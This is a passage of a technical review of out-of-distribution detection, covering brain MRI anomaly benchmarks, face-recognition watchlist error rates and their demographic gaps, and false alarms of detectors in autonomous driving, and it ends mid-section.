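The easiest inputs to reject are images that are not brain scans at all. Gupta and Monga (2026), in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification*, built a web application that sorts brain images into three types of tumour and "no tumour". A first check rejects colour images. A second rejects an image if its Mahalanobis distance is above 80, its largest softmax probability is below 0.80, or its entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the four classes, is above 1.0. (With natural logarithms the entropy rule is redundant, because four probabilities with a largest value of at least 0.80 have an entropy of at most 0.72.)

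Gupta and Monga tested the system on 50 brain scans and 50 outsiders, such as photographs and X-rays, and it classified 99 of the 100 correctly. The sample is small, so even a detector that caught all 50 outsiders could have a true miss rate of about 6%. The published rates are also hard to reconcile. An image has to pass both checks, so the full system should raise at least as many false alarms as the colour check alone, yet its false-positive rate is 2% and the colour check's is 6%. Treating genuine scans as the positives doesn't resolve this, because the true-positive rates then conflict in the same way. Gupta and Monga call the benchmark preliminary and say that a harder test, on MRI slices with artefacts and images from other medical scanners, is still to be done.

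In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) had already run a test of that kind on a different network, which grades gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from T1-weighted scans of adults. The detector estimates the probability density of the network's features at five stages of processing. The known test scans include 80 from a Swiss hospital that supplied no training data, so a detector that flags every scan from a new hospital does badly.

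Some of the unknown scans were made by altering 75 known scans in ten ways to simulate artefacts, and others came from public collections. FPR95 here is the percentage of known scans wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unknown ones.

| Unknown scans | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Abdomen or lower spine | 100 | 0 |
| Simulated motion, ghosting or noise | 100 | 0 |
| Head CT | 99.1 | 3.9 |
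| T1 with a contrast agent | 96.4 | 15.5 |
| Simulated change of brightness curve | 78.2 | 67.7 |
| Simulated misalignment | 74.3 | 67.7 |
| Simulated loss of resolution | 61.6 | 90.3 |
| Brain tumours in children | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| Gliomas in sub-Saharan African patients | 60.1 | 85.2 |
| Brains after epilepsy surgery | 67.2 | 72.3 |
| Healthy adults | 62.7 | 83.9 |
| Stroke | 59.0 | 82.6 |

The detector was perfect on the wrong organ and on several artefacts, but only a little better than chance on stroke. It would rarely stop the network from giving a stroke patient a glioma grade without also flagging most of the genuine glioma scans. Across all the unknown scans, the new detector had an AUROC of 84.6%, compared with 80.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 46.6% for maximum softmax probability, which are both simpler scores.

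### The MOOD challenge

Lotfi and colleagues chose their own unknowns and published them, which lets later researchers tune detectors to the list. The Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge, which began in 2020, keeps its test set secret to prevent this. *MOOD 2020* (Zimmerer, Full and colleagues, 2022) describes the first edition. Teams receive 800 brain MRI scans and 550 abdominal CT scans without known abnormalities, and must use the same approach for both. They submit their software, which the organisers run on the hidden scans. The software must score each scan in one task and each voxel in the other.

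The organisers made most of the anomalies by altering normal scans. In some scans they changed only a small region, by adding a tumour, shuffling voxels or inserting an everyday picture such as a gorilla (after an experiment in which radiologists overlooked one in a lung scan). In others they changed the whole scan, for example by blurring it heavily, removing slices or deforming it slightly. They also included a few rare medical conditions that occurred naturally. Because the organisers know exactly which voxels they changed, the labels for the artificial anomalies are far more precise than a radiologist's outline of a lesion.

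The detectors' results varied widely between kinds of anomaly, and Zimmerer and colleagues concluded that it was hard to recommend any of them for clinical practice. The 2024 design document describes a similar pattern over the first four editions, with some methods performing very well on particular cases but often poorly on clinically relevant anomalies. The organisers have since added more medically significant cases and replaced the voxel-level metric with one that counts objects. They report better results on medical conditions but say that much still needs to improve.

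A good MOOD score is evidence that a detector can find anomalies its developers have not seen. It is weaker evidence that the detector can find disease, because strong entries train on artificial anomalies of their own, typically patches copied from one place and pasted into another. A network trained this way may learn to recognise the edge of the patch. *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge* (2023), which describes an entry to the 2022 edition, checks for this with smooth-edged anomalies. The check was designed to confirm that networks trained on sharp-edged anomalies did not generalise to smooth-edged ones.

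MOOD also does not test whether a detector can handle new scanners or older patients. All its brain scans are of healthy people aged 22 to 35, taken on the same equipment with the same protocol, so a detector that treats every 70-year-old brain as abnormal could still win.

The organisers publish a few toy examples, scans with a uniform sphere inserted, so that teams can check that their software runs. In 2020 the teams' ranking correlated strongly with their performance on a toy test set, and Zimmerer and colleagues suggested using such a set during development. The correlation may not hold once teams design their methods for the toy examples. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) presents an entry with a rule for uniform regions. The rule counts the voxels at each of 4,096 brightness levels and flags any level whose count is more than four standard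 deviations above the training average. It finds the toy spheres, but its designers say it can detect only uniform anomalies.

### *OpenMIBOOD*: three grades of shift

Gutbrod and colleagues adapted OpenOOD, the photograph benchmark, to medicine. They built three tests, on tissue slides, keyhole surgery and brain MRI, and ran 24 post-hoc detectors on each. In the brain test, a network learns to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people using T1-weighted scans from one collection, OASIS-3. The unknown scans fall into three grades:

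| Grade | Brain test |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift | T2-weighted scans; T1-weighted scans from a scanner model withheld from training |
| Near-OOD | Stroke; large gliomas; CT scans of OASIS-3 participants |
| Far-OOD | MRI of the heart; MRI of the abdomen |

CT scans are hard to label as in- or out-of-distribution because the people and their diagnoses belong to the known classes. Gutbrod and colleagues count them as near-OOD because brain shrinkage, which the network relies on, is less visible on CT, so they expect its predictions to be unreliable. This brings the definition closer to what clinicians care about, but it rests on the benchmark designers' expectation of failure rather than a measurement of it.

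The table gives AUROC in percent for nine of the detectors. The last column averages near-OOD results over all three medical tests.

| Detector | Brain: covariate | Brain: near | Brain: far | All tests: near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 |
| ViM | 99 | 98 | 100 | 81 |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 96 | 96 | 100 | 79 |
| Nearest neighbours | 99 | 98 | 100 | 72 |
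| ReAct | 45 | 70 | 78 | 59 |
| ASH | 71 | 77 | 91 | 58 |
| Softmax | 37 | 54 | 78 | 53 |
| NNGuide | 35 | 57 | 76 | 52 |
| Energy | 34 | 49 | 70 | 49 |

NNGuide, which once led the OpenOOD ranking for ImageNet, is barely above chance on the medical near-OOD average, and ReAct and ASH, which also do well on ImageNet, are not much better. Detectors that measure distance between features rank highest. ViM, which combines features with logits, came closest to working in both settings, averaging 81% on the medical tests and 72% on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar reversal on their sorting machine. The proposed explanation, similar to the one for the sorting machine, is that medical images vary less than photographs and have fewer classes, so the features of known images may form tighter clusters. The Alzheimer's classifier is also fairly weak, with an F1 score of 74%, which may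 limit detectors that rely on its outputs.

The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector scored best, but its figures are probably too high because it learned its layer weights partly from unknown images. Gutbrod and colleagues mark its results as potentially misleading. They also tuned the other methods' settings on a validation portion of the near-OOD datasets, so none of these figures measures how well a method detects a disease that nobody anticipated.

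The winning method almost perfectly separated one set of tissue slides whose cell type, species, scanner and laboratory all differed from the training data. It did much worse on another set from the same scanner and laboratory, where only the cell type was new. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that the method's success depends heavily on covariate shift, which shows up in the early layers it uses.

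The same thing probably happened with stroke. The winner averaged 99.46% over the three near-OOD brain sets, so its AUROC on stroke was at least 98%. Those stroke scans come from ATLAS, the collection on which Lotfi and colleagues' detector scored 59%. The two tests used different detectors and preparation, but they also used different known scans. OASIS-3 is a single collection, so a scan from anywhere else may look different whatever disease it shows. The gliomas in Lotfi and colleagues' test come from many hospitals, so a scan's origin is a much poorer clue there. A near-perfect score on the stroke set can therefore mean that the detector has recognised images from another hospital.

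### Brightness counts against deep networks

If detectors respond mainly to a scan's appearance, a much simpler statistic might work as well. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) proposed using only a histogram, which counts the voxels at each brightness level. This method took second place in the scan-level task of MOOD 2022.

In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) compared a detector based on brightness histograms with deep detectors. For the histogram method, they rescaled each scan's brightness, computed its histogram, compressed the histogram with principal component analysis, and measured the distance to the nearest training scan. The histogram does not record where any voxel is in the scan.

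The known scans show vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour near the ear, which a network outlines. The middle columns give the percentage of unknown scans missed when the detector accepts 95% of known ones. "MOOD winner" is a reimplementation of the best 2022 entry, and the ensemble measures disagreement between five networks. The last column, from a companion paper discussed below, gives the fall in the tumour network's average Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1, when it processes every unknown scan.

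| Unknown scans | Histogram | MOOD winner | Ensemble | Dice lost with no detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma | 0 | 10 | 81 | 0.06 |
| Healthy brains | 0 | 11 | 100 | 0.07 |
| New scanners and protocols | 0 | 15 | 66 | 0.03 |
| Simulated stripes | 0 | 88 | 77 | 0.08 |
| Simulated loss of resolution | 9 | 57 | 77 | 0.06 |
| Simulated motion | 0 | 73 | 88 | 0.01 |
| Simulated local corruption | 47 | 30 | 75 | – |

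Vasiliuk and colleagues created the stripes by altering points in k-space, the frequency data from which a scanner computes its image. Each altered point adds a regular pattern to the whole image. They imitated motion by adding shifted copies of the image or by using a standard simulator.

On these MRI tests, a simple brightness histogram beat the deep detectors, with an average miss rate of 8%. The best deep method, which compares compressed network features, missed 21%, and the MOOD winner missed 41%. The MOOD winner did best only on local corruption, which closely resembles the anomalies it was trained on and, according to Vasiliuk and colleagues, corresponds to no process in medical imaging. On chest CT, the histogram did worse than the MOOD winner, missing 43% on average against 36%, and it missed 88% of scans from new scanners.

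The histogram's perfect scores reflect the design of the test as much as the quality of the method. The healthy brain scans, for instance, came from other manufacturers' scanners and lacked the contrast agent used in the known scans, so a detector could reject them without detecting that the tumour was absent. Vasiliuk and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend running simple methods first to expose such differences. They also varied the strength of an artefact over five levels. The histogram worked from the faintest level, while the uncertainty scores became effective only at the third.

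### Whether rejecting the scan helps

In the companion paper, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, ask how much harm the unknown scans would have done. An outlining network can still be right on an unfamiliar scan, so they measure what the detector saves. With $S_0$ as the network's average score on known scans and $S(x)$ as its score on an unknown scan $x$, the expected performance drop is

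$$\text{EPD} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[(S_0 - S(x)) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x \text{ accepted}]\right]$$

The threshold again accepts 95% of known scans, and lower values of the metric are better. If a network has an average Dice score of 0.90 on known scans and scores 0.88 and 0.30 on two unknown ones, the metric is (0.02 + 0.60)/2, or 0.31, when both are accepted. When only the scan with the 0.30 score is rejected, the metric is (0.02 + 0)/2, or 0.01, because a rejected scan counts as zero.

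The detectors rank differently on this measure than on AUROC. A version of ODIN had an average AUROC of 0.89 on the MRI tests, but its drop of 0.06 was slightly worse than the 0.05 drop with no detector, because the method requires changes to the outlining network. The entropy of the network's output had an AUROC of 0.47, which is below chance, but the best drop, at −0.01. It accepted many unfamiliar scans that the network handled well. On CT, where unfamiliar scans reduced performance more, the best detector cut the average drop from 0.38 to 0.15.

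Simulated motion lowered the network's performance by only 0.01, so the histogram's perfect detection of it would mostly have discarded usable scans. EPD does not fully measure this waste. A detector that rejects every scan from a new scanner gets a drop of zero, which looks better than the 0.03 from accepting them all, even though the hospital with that scanner would get no results. A clinic would also need to know what share of usable scans the detector rejects.

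### Finding lesions after training on healthy brains

A detector can also learn what healthy brains look like and mark anything that deviates, which would help a radiologist find any kind of lesion. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (December 2025) ran the largest comparison of such methods. They trained the detectors on nearly 3,000 T1-weighted and 3,000 T2-weighted scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89, from six scanners. The test set has 2,221 T1-weighted and 1,262 T2-weighted scans of healthy people and of patients with tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis or white matter hyperintensities (small bright spots common in older brains).

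They score the marked region $A$ against an expert's outline $B$ with the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Most studies choose the threshold that gives the best Dice score on the test set. Frotscher and colleagues instead fixed it on 92 separate validation scans, then computed the Dice score both at that threshold and at the best one for the test set. The table gives the two scores in that order. Disyre learns to repair artificial defects, FAE reconstructs features extracted by a network trained on photographs, and PatchCore measures how far a scan's features are from stored features of healthy brains.

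| Lesions | Disyre | FAE | PatchCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, T2 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.37 / 0.37 |
| Tumours, T1 | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.32 / 0.33 |
| Stroke, familiar scanners, T1 | 0.43 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| Stroke, new scanners, T1 | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.17 |
| Stroke, mostly small lesions, T1 | 0.19 / 0.20 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.05 |
| Multiple sclerosis, T2 | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.06 |
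| White matter hyperintensities, T1 | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.05 / 0.07 |

Contrast has a large effect. Disyre's score for tumours more than doubles from T1 to T2, where tumours are bright. Size matters as much, and the scores for small lesions are so low that the marked regions hardly overlap the real ones. (Dice is harsh on small lesions, because an error of a few voxels is a large share of the total.)

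Choosing the threshold on the test set makes little difference for large tumours, but it more than triples PatchCore's score for multiple sclerosis, from 0.015 to 0.058. Even the fixed threshold gives somewhat optimistic scores, because the validation scans came from the same patient collections as the test scans and included every type of lesion in the test. The threshold therefore suits diseases the developers already knew about.

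To separate the effect of the scanner from that of lesion size, Frotscher and colleagues compared stroke patients with similar amounts of damage. Among the quarter of patients with the most damage, Disyre did significantly worse on scans from scanners absent from training. The scores of PatchCore and most other methods that compare features fell less, but were lower to begin with. For small lesions the scanner made less difference, because the scores were already poor.

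The same fixed threshold also produced different false-alarm rates on healthy people. PatchCore flagged 0.03% of voxels in a group whose scans resembled the training data and 1.8% in a group from older, weaker scanners, about 57 times the rate. Disyre's rate ranged from 0.04% to 0.2%. At a resolution of one millimetre, 0.2% of a million voxels is two cubic centimetres of healthy tissue, which is larger than many real lesions.

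False alarms rose with age for every method, probably because normal ageing changes the brain. All the methods also flagged more tissue in men than in women. In T1-weighted scans of healthy people, FAE marked about 1.05% of voxels in men and 0.60% in women, and Disyre marked 0.14% and 0.10%. A hospital that set one threshold for everybody would therefore send more healthy older men for review. Frotscher and colleagues suggest adapting thresholds to the scanner or to the patient's age and sex, which would require enough healthy scans from each group.

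More training data alone is unlikely to remove these errors. When Frotscher and colleagues cut the training set to 92 scans, about 3% of its original size, six of the seven methods they retested found lesions almost as well as before.

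## Tests on face datasets

A face-search watchlist holds photographs of the people an operator wants to find, such as known cheats at a casino. Nearly everyone who passes the camera is absent from the list, so searching it is an open-set task in which the system should reject most faces as unknown.

### The two error rates

A face system computes a similarity $s(x,g)$ between the photograph $x$ and each person $g$ on the list, and reports a match if the highest similarity reaches a threshold $\theta$. It can make two kinds of error:

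$$\text{FPIR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{searches for unlisted people with } \max_g s(x,g) \ge \theta}{\text{all searches for unlisted people}}$$

$$\text{FNIR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{searches for listed people that do not return them at or above } \theta}{\text{all searches for listed people}}$$

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of unlisted people the system matches to somebody on the list. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of listed people it fails to find. Raising the threshold lowers the FPIR and raises the FNIR.

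Face researchers often call a false match a false alarm and a failure to match an enrolled face a miss, because the alarm sounds when a face matches. OOD researchers use the words the other way round, so they would call a false match a miss.

### The effect of list size

The risk to a passer-by grows with the list, because each entry is another chance of a false match. If two strangers match with probability $p$ and the comparisons are independent, a search of $N$ entries gives

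$$\text{FPIR} = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

When $Np$ is small, the FPIR is close to $Np$. If $p$ is one in a million and the list has 10,000 people, the FPIR is about 1%, so 100,000 unlisted passers-by produce about 1,000 false matches. If ten listed people also walked past and the system found them all, only about 1% of its alerts would be correct.

| People on the list | FPIR when $p$ is 1 in a million | False matches per 100,000 strangers | $p$ needed for an FPIR of 0.1% |
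|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 50 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 995 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 63% | 63,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 12 million | over 99.99% | nearly all | 1 in 12 billion |

In *Face Recognition*, a talk on evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) applies the table's first row to a casino. A casino with 10,000 visitors a day and a list of 500 known cheats would get five false matches a day. The table also explains why ROC, a face recognition company, argues that tests comparing two photographs at a time should now report results at $p$ of one in 10 million and one in 100 million. ROC acknowledges that measuring such small rates takes a lot of data.

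The comparisons in a search are not independent, because they all use the same photograph. If 100,000 passers-by produce 1,000 falsely matching pairs, but each affected person matches ten entries, only 100 people trigger an alert and the FPIR is 0.1% instead of 1%. Because of this dependence, the FPIR can be lower than $Np$ but not higher, provided $p$ is the average rate for the comparisons the system makes. Grother notes that for some algorithms the FPIR stays roughly constant as the list grows, so an operator has to measure it on a list of realistic size.

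### How a face system rejects a stranger

Most systems use a network trained on large collections of other people's faces. The network turns a face into a feature vector, and the system stores one vector, called a template, for each listed person. It compares each new face with every template, usually by cosine similarity. The operator can add a person without retraining the network, which an ordinary classifier does not allow. The rule for rejecting unlisted people is close to the nearest-neighbour score used in OOD detection.

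Operators usually choose the threshold to meet a target FPIR, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025. The target may reflect a security policy or the number of alerts that staff can review. Similarity scores are not probabilities, and their scale differs between developers and often between versions of the same software. An operator who installs an update may therefore need a new threshold.

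*A Survey on Open Set Recognition* describes an alternative that uses the ratio of the two highest scores instead of the highest score alone. The ratio shows how far the top score stands above the second but not how high either one is, so scores of 0.8 and 0.4 count the same as 0.4 and 0.2. The ratio also works badly if the list holds two photographs of one person under different names, because both would score highly and the system might reject that person.

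An investigator can also search with no threshold, in which case the system always returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the best eight. Grother points out that the algorithm's false-alarm rate is then 100%, because it returns candidates even when the person is not in the database. This is closed-set recognition, and a human reviewer has to reject all the wrong candidates. Reviewers find unfamiliar faces hard to compare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 tied to misidentification.

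### Public datasets and their gaps

*Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (Vareto, Linghu and colleagues, 2023) uses three public datasets, each covering a different part of the problem.

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) has 13,233 photographs of almost 6,000 people. Its makers designed it for verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Other researchers later proposed unofficial open-set splits. The split that Vareto and colleagues use has 602 listed people, 1,070 strangers for training and 4,096 different strangers for testing. Most of the pictures are clear and close to frontal, so LFW results are weak evidence of performance on surveillance footage. The dataset is also too small to measure error rates precisely at strict thresholds. With about 9,300 test photographs, a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1%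 depends on at most ten images, and the true rate could be half or nearly twice the measured one because of sampling error alone.

IJB-C, a benchmark from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, has an official open-set protocol. It divides its people into two galleries and enrols only one, so half the people in the test searches have no match. The enrolled photographs are mostly good stills, whereas many test images are blurred video frames or low-resolution stills. This covariate shift is realistic for a watchlist, but the proportion of unenrolled people is far lower than on a street. That lower proportion would make the share of alerts that are correct look much too high, though it does not bias either error rate.

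The UCCS dataset consists of surveillance pictures taken on a university campus in varied weather. Hats, sunglasses and tree branches hide parts of some faces. The dataset has 1,085 listed people, with about 20 images each. The software must first find the faces, and anything it mistakes for a face counts as an additional unknown input. These background patches are probably easier to reject than strangers' faces, so they may lower the measured false positive identification rate (FPIR). Because the pictures come from one campus, they also cover a narrow range of ages and places.

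### Training on strangers

Vareto and colleagues asked whether a system rejects strangers better after training on some. They kept the large feature network fixed and trained a small adapter network on top of it, using the listed people and a set of strangers. For strangers, their maximal-entropy loss is the same as outlier exposure, in that it trains the adapter to give every listed person an equal probability. For listed people it subtracts a margin $m$ from the correct logit before softmax:

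$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \begin{cases} -\log \dfrac{e^{z_g - m}}{e^{z_g - m} + \sum_{j \ne g} e^{z_j}} & \text{if } x \text{ shows listed person } g \\[2ex] -\dfrac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j \in G} \log p_j(x) & \text{if } x \text{ shows a stranger} \end{cases}$$

The margin makes training stricter. If the correct person has a logit of 2 and the other two listed people have logits of 1 and 0, the correct person's probability is 0.67. The margin of 0.4 used in the experiments lowers this to 0.57, so the network has to separate the person further from the others to reach the same loss.

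Vareto and colleagues also tested the objectosphere loss, from earlier work. It gives strangers equal probabilities too, but adds a penalty on the length of the feature vector that pushes strangers' vectors towards zero and listed people's vectors above a set length. The test compares faces by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so it does not use this difference directly. They tried similarity measures that include length but ran into problems they did not resolve.

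The table shows the percentage of searches for listed people in which the right person ranked first and scored above the threshold. All results use ArcFace, the strongest of three feature networks on these two datasets. "Similarity only" has no adapter. At an FPIR of 100% the system accepts everyone, so the result is the same as in a closed-set test.

| Dataset and method | FPIR 100% | FPIR 10% | FPIR 1% | FPIR 0.1% |
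|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCCS, similarity only | 93 | 88 | 70 | 35 |
| UCCS, adapter without strangers | 89 | 83 | 66 | 31 |
| UCCS, objectosphere | 91 | 90 | 72 | 34 |
| UCCS, maximal entropy | 92 | 89 | 73 | 36 |
| IJB-C, similarity only | 90 | 88 | 77 | 39 |
| IJB-C, adapter without strangers | 67 | 57 | 45 | 35 |
| IJB-C, objectosphere | 83 | 74 | 54 | 38 |
| IJB-C, maximal entropy | 87 | 82 | 71 | 41 |

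Scores fall from left to right by much more than most methods differ from each other. One system correctly names 93% of listed students when it cannot reject anyone, but only 35% when it is allowed to falsely match at most one stranger in a thousand.

Training on strangers helped somewhat on UCCS, where they came from the same cameras as the test strangers. The gain was larger with a weaker feature network, VGGFace2, where maximal entropy raised the share found at an FPIR of 1% from 45% to 57%. On IJB-C, the training strangers came from LFW, whose clear portraits look different from blurred video frames, and the adapter did worse than plain similarity at every setting in the table except the strictest. An extra "stranger" class did worse still, finding 28% at an FPIR of 0.1%.

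When Vareto and colleagues replaced the LFW strangers in the training data with IJB-C's second gallery, maximal entropy beat plain similarity and gave their best results on that dataset. But the people in the second gallery are also the strangers in the test, so the network had trained on the same people it was supposed to treat as unknown. They present the result as an upper limit and say that a real watchlist would rarely have this advantage. In tests on photographs of objects, the results of outlier exposure also depended on which outliers were used in training.

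The adapter also makes enrolment harder, because the operator has to retrain it for each new person. Training took between 20 minutes and three hours on one graphics card. That may be acceptable for a list that rarely changes, but not for one that staff update throughout the day.

### NIST's one-to-many tests

NIST tests face search on a far larger scale. Companies submit software, which NIST runs on photographs the developers never see. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used more than 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people, including mugshots, profile views, webcam pictures and images taken without the subject's cooperation. NIST treats each algorithm as a black box, so the results do not show whether a developer trained it to reject strangers.

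The best algorithms now make few errors on good photographs. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (July 2024) reported that an algorithm from NEC missed only 0.15% of listed people at an FPIR of 0.1%. Another developer, IDEMIA Public Security (August 2026), reported ranking first in most scenarios of the latest NIST test, which includes a gallery of 12 million people. It also reported over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry on the test that pairs visa photographs with border photographs.

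Poor images have been much harder to match. Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment* reported in 2020 that the company's algorithm, then top-ranked for profile photographs, failed to find 39% of people at an FPIR of 0.1%. Newer software can do better. For his 2026 talk, Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million other people and searched with ten algorithms. A search using a full profile photograph from 2014 returned the portrait in first place with a high score. Other photographs in the same trial produced a weak match or none, and photographs of one man cannot establish an error rate.

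Faces also change with age. In a test with a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs, one algorithm failed to find 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men who had enrolled as young teenagers ten years earlier. People between 30 and 60 were the easiest to recognise.

Grother says that a face search will succeed every time if the software is recent and among the best, the earlier photograph is not too old, and the new one is unmanipulated and of adequate quality. The person must also be in the database. This is the closed-set assumption, so the claim does not cover people who are not in the database.

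A bad photograph can also make the system accept a stranger. Grother shows two very small images of different people, one only 32 by 24 pixels, that received a high similarity score, so the threshold can't be relied on to reject poor images. Turning the head to the side raised both kinds of error. He recommends keeping anomalous images out of the network, which requires checking image quality before applying the similarity threshold.

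Two other causes of false matches, identical twins and errors in the records, are harder to remove. Twins are the extreme case of near-OOD input. If a database lists one person under two names, a correct match between the two records counts as a false positive. ImageNet tests can have a similar error when a photograph of a known object is included among the "unknown" images.

### False matches by sex and region of birth

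A single threshold can give very different error rates for different groups. NIST measures this by searching 858,098 application photographs against a gallery of border photographs of 349,746 people. It groups people by sex and by four regions of birth, and uses the same threshold for everyone because a working system usually cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the photograph.

For one example algorithm, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on who is in the gallery, which holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur mainly within a group and rise in proportion to its size, gallery size explains a factor of only 3.4 for East Asian women.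 Per gallery entry, the FPIR would then still be about 60 times as high for East Asian women, and 50 times as high for West African women, as for eastern European women. The smaller unadjusted ratio for West African women therefore mostly reflects how few of them are in this gallery.

Grother gives a simpler example with two groups and no false matches across groups. One group has 20,000 people on the list and a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The other has 80,000 people and a rate of 1 in 10 million. If the operator searches for 1,000 unlisted people from each group, the first group gets about 200 false matches and the second about 8, even though the second makes up most of the list.

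These gaps also make a nominal FPIR misleading. One of Grother's charts sets the threshold for an FPIR of 0.2%, but the rate for East Asian women was 1 in 16, about 31 times the nominal rate. The gaps differ greatly between algorithms, and some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, so the problem is not inherent in the faces. An operator who keeps an uneven algorithm can raise the threshold until the rate for the worst-affected group is acceptable, but the system will then miss more listed people in every group.

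Failures to find listed people have a different main cause. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes them as strongly dependent on image quality, which better cameras and lighting can improve. Better photography would not remove a gap like the one for East Asian women, because the search photographs in that test were already high quality.

### A fixed low rate compared with an average

Face researchers have long judged systems at a low, fixed false positive identification rate (FPIR). NIST's report *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)* describes a $25,000 prize for the algorithm that missed the fewest people at an FPIR of 0.1% when searching faces from video against 691,282 portraits. According to ROC, NIST's public table for mugshots used an FPIR of 0.3% in 2025.

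OOD researchers more often report AUROC, which averages over every threshold. FPIRs from 0 to 0.1% make up only a thousandth of that average. A system that found no listed people in this range, and all of them above it, would have an AUROC of 0.999 and be useless at the setting the prize required.

The choice of measure can change which method scores higher. On IJB-C, plain similarity scored 6 percentage points higher than maximal entropy at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 10%, but 2 points lower at 0.1%. An average over all thresholds would favour plain similarity, because nine tenths of the FPIR range lies above 10%. The difference at 0.1% is small, but a watchlist operator would still want to compare the methods at that stricter setting.

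FPR95 does fix a threshold, but a much looser one. The street-scene version corresponds to an FPIR of 5%, or 5,000 false matches per 100,000 strangers. The image-classification version puts no limit on the FPIR. In the tests by Li and colleagues, maximum softmax probability accepted two out of three unknown images. At that rate, a watchlist system would raise an alert for the same share of passers-by.

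Face researchers can set the false positive identification rate (FPIR) in advance because they can easily collect realistic photographs of people who are not on the list. Collecting images of every object that might fall off a lorry is much harder. The chosen rate applies only to strangers and images like those in the test. If an operator sets the threshold on clear portraits of one population, the FPIR may be much higher with a distant camera in a city with a different population. The calibration photographs therefore have to come from the camera the system will use and the population it will be used on.

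## Tests of the detector inside a whole system

An engineer who puts a detector in a car has to choose a false positive rate before the system is switched on, as a face-search operator does. The detector then applies the same threshold to every frame. How useful the detector is depends on how often its alarms are right and how the car responds to them.

### False alarms when unknowns are rare

Suppose a camera takes 10 images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and one image in 10,000 shows an unknown object. That makes 3.6 unknown images an hour. A detector that catches 80% of them raises about 3 correct alarms. If it also flags 5% of ordinary images, it raises about 1,800 false ones, or one every two seconds, so only about one alarm in 600 is right. With $\pi$ as the share of unknown images, $t$ as the share of them caught and $f$ as the false-alarm rate:

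$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

This detector would do well on a benchmark, with an AUROC of about 96% if the scores of known and unknown images follow bell curves of equal width. Even if it caught every unknown image at the same false-alarm rate, only one alarm in 500 would be correct, because unknown images are so rare. Raising the threshold until half the alarms were correct would leave it catching only about 1% of the unknown images. Rarity has the same effect on the alerts from a watchlist camera.

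Engineers can cut false alarms by having the system raise an alarm only after the detector flags several frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, the probability of three consecutive false flags would be 0.05³, or about 4.5 false alarms an hour instead of 1,800. Waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about three metres.

But successive frames look nearly alike, so the detector tends to repeat its errors. If each misleading shadow triggers the detector for 20 frames, the 1,800 false frames form 90 episodes an hour, and the rule of three removes none of them. Unknown frames also come in runs. If each unknown object stays in view for three seconds, 3.6 unknown frames an hour amount to about one object every eight hours. The car has about 750 false episodes in that time. Smoothing also can't recover an object that the detector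 misses in every frame.

Counting episodes therefore makes more sense than counting frames. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a monitor that predicts whether a car's planned path will lead to a collision. The paper treats a run of flagged frames as one alarm, and counts it as false if no hazard occurs during the run or in the next three seconds. It then compares monitors at 0.5, 1 and 2 false alarms a minute. Even the strictest setting allows 30 false alarms an hour, which would be intolerable if each one stopped the car.

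### Choosing the threshold beforehand

Yan and colleagues fixed their *DriveOSS* thresholds on validation scenes before testing. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, had built a metric around this practice in 2024. At a threshold $\theta$, they combine the share of known images that the system accepts and labels correctly (CCR) with the share of unknown images that it rejects (URR):

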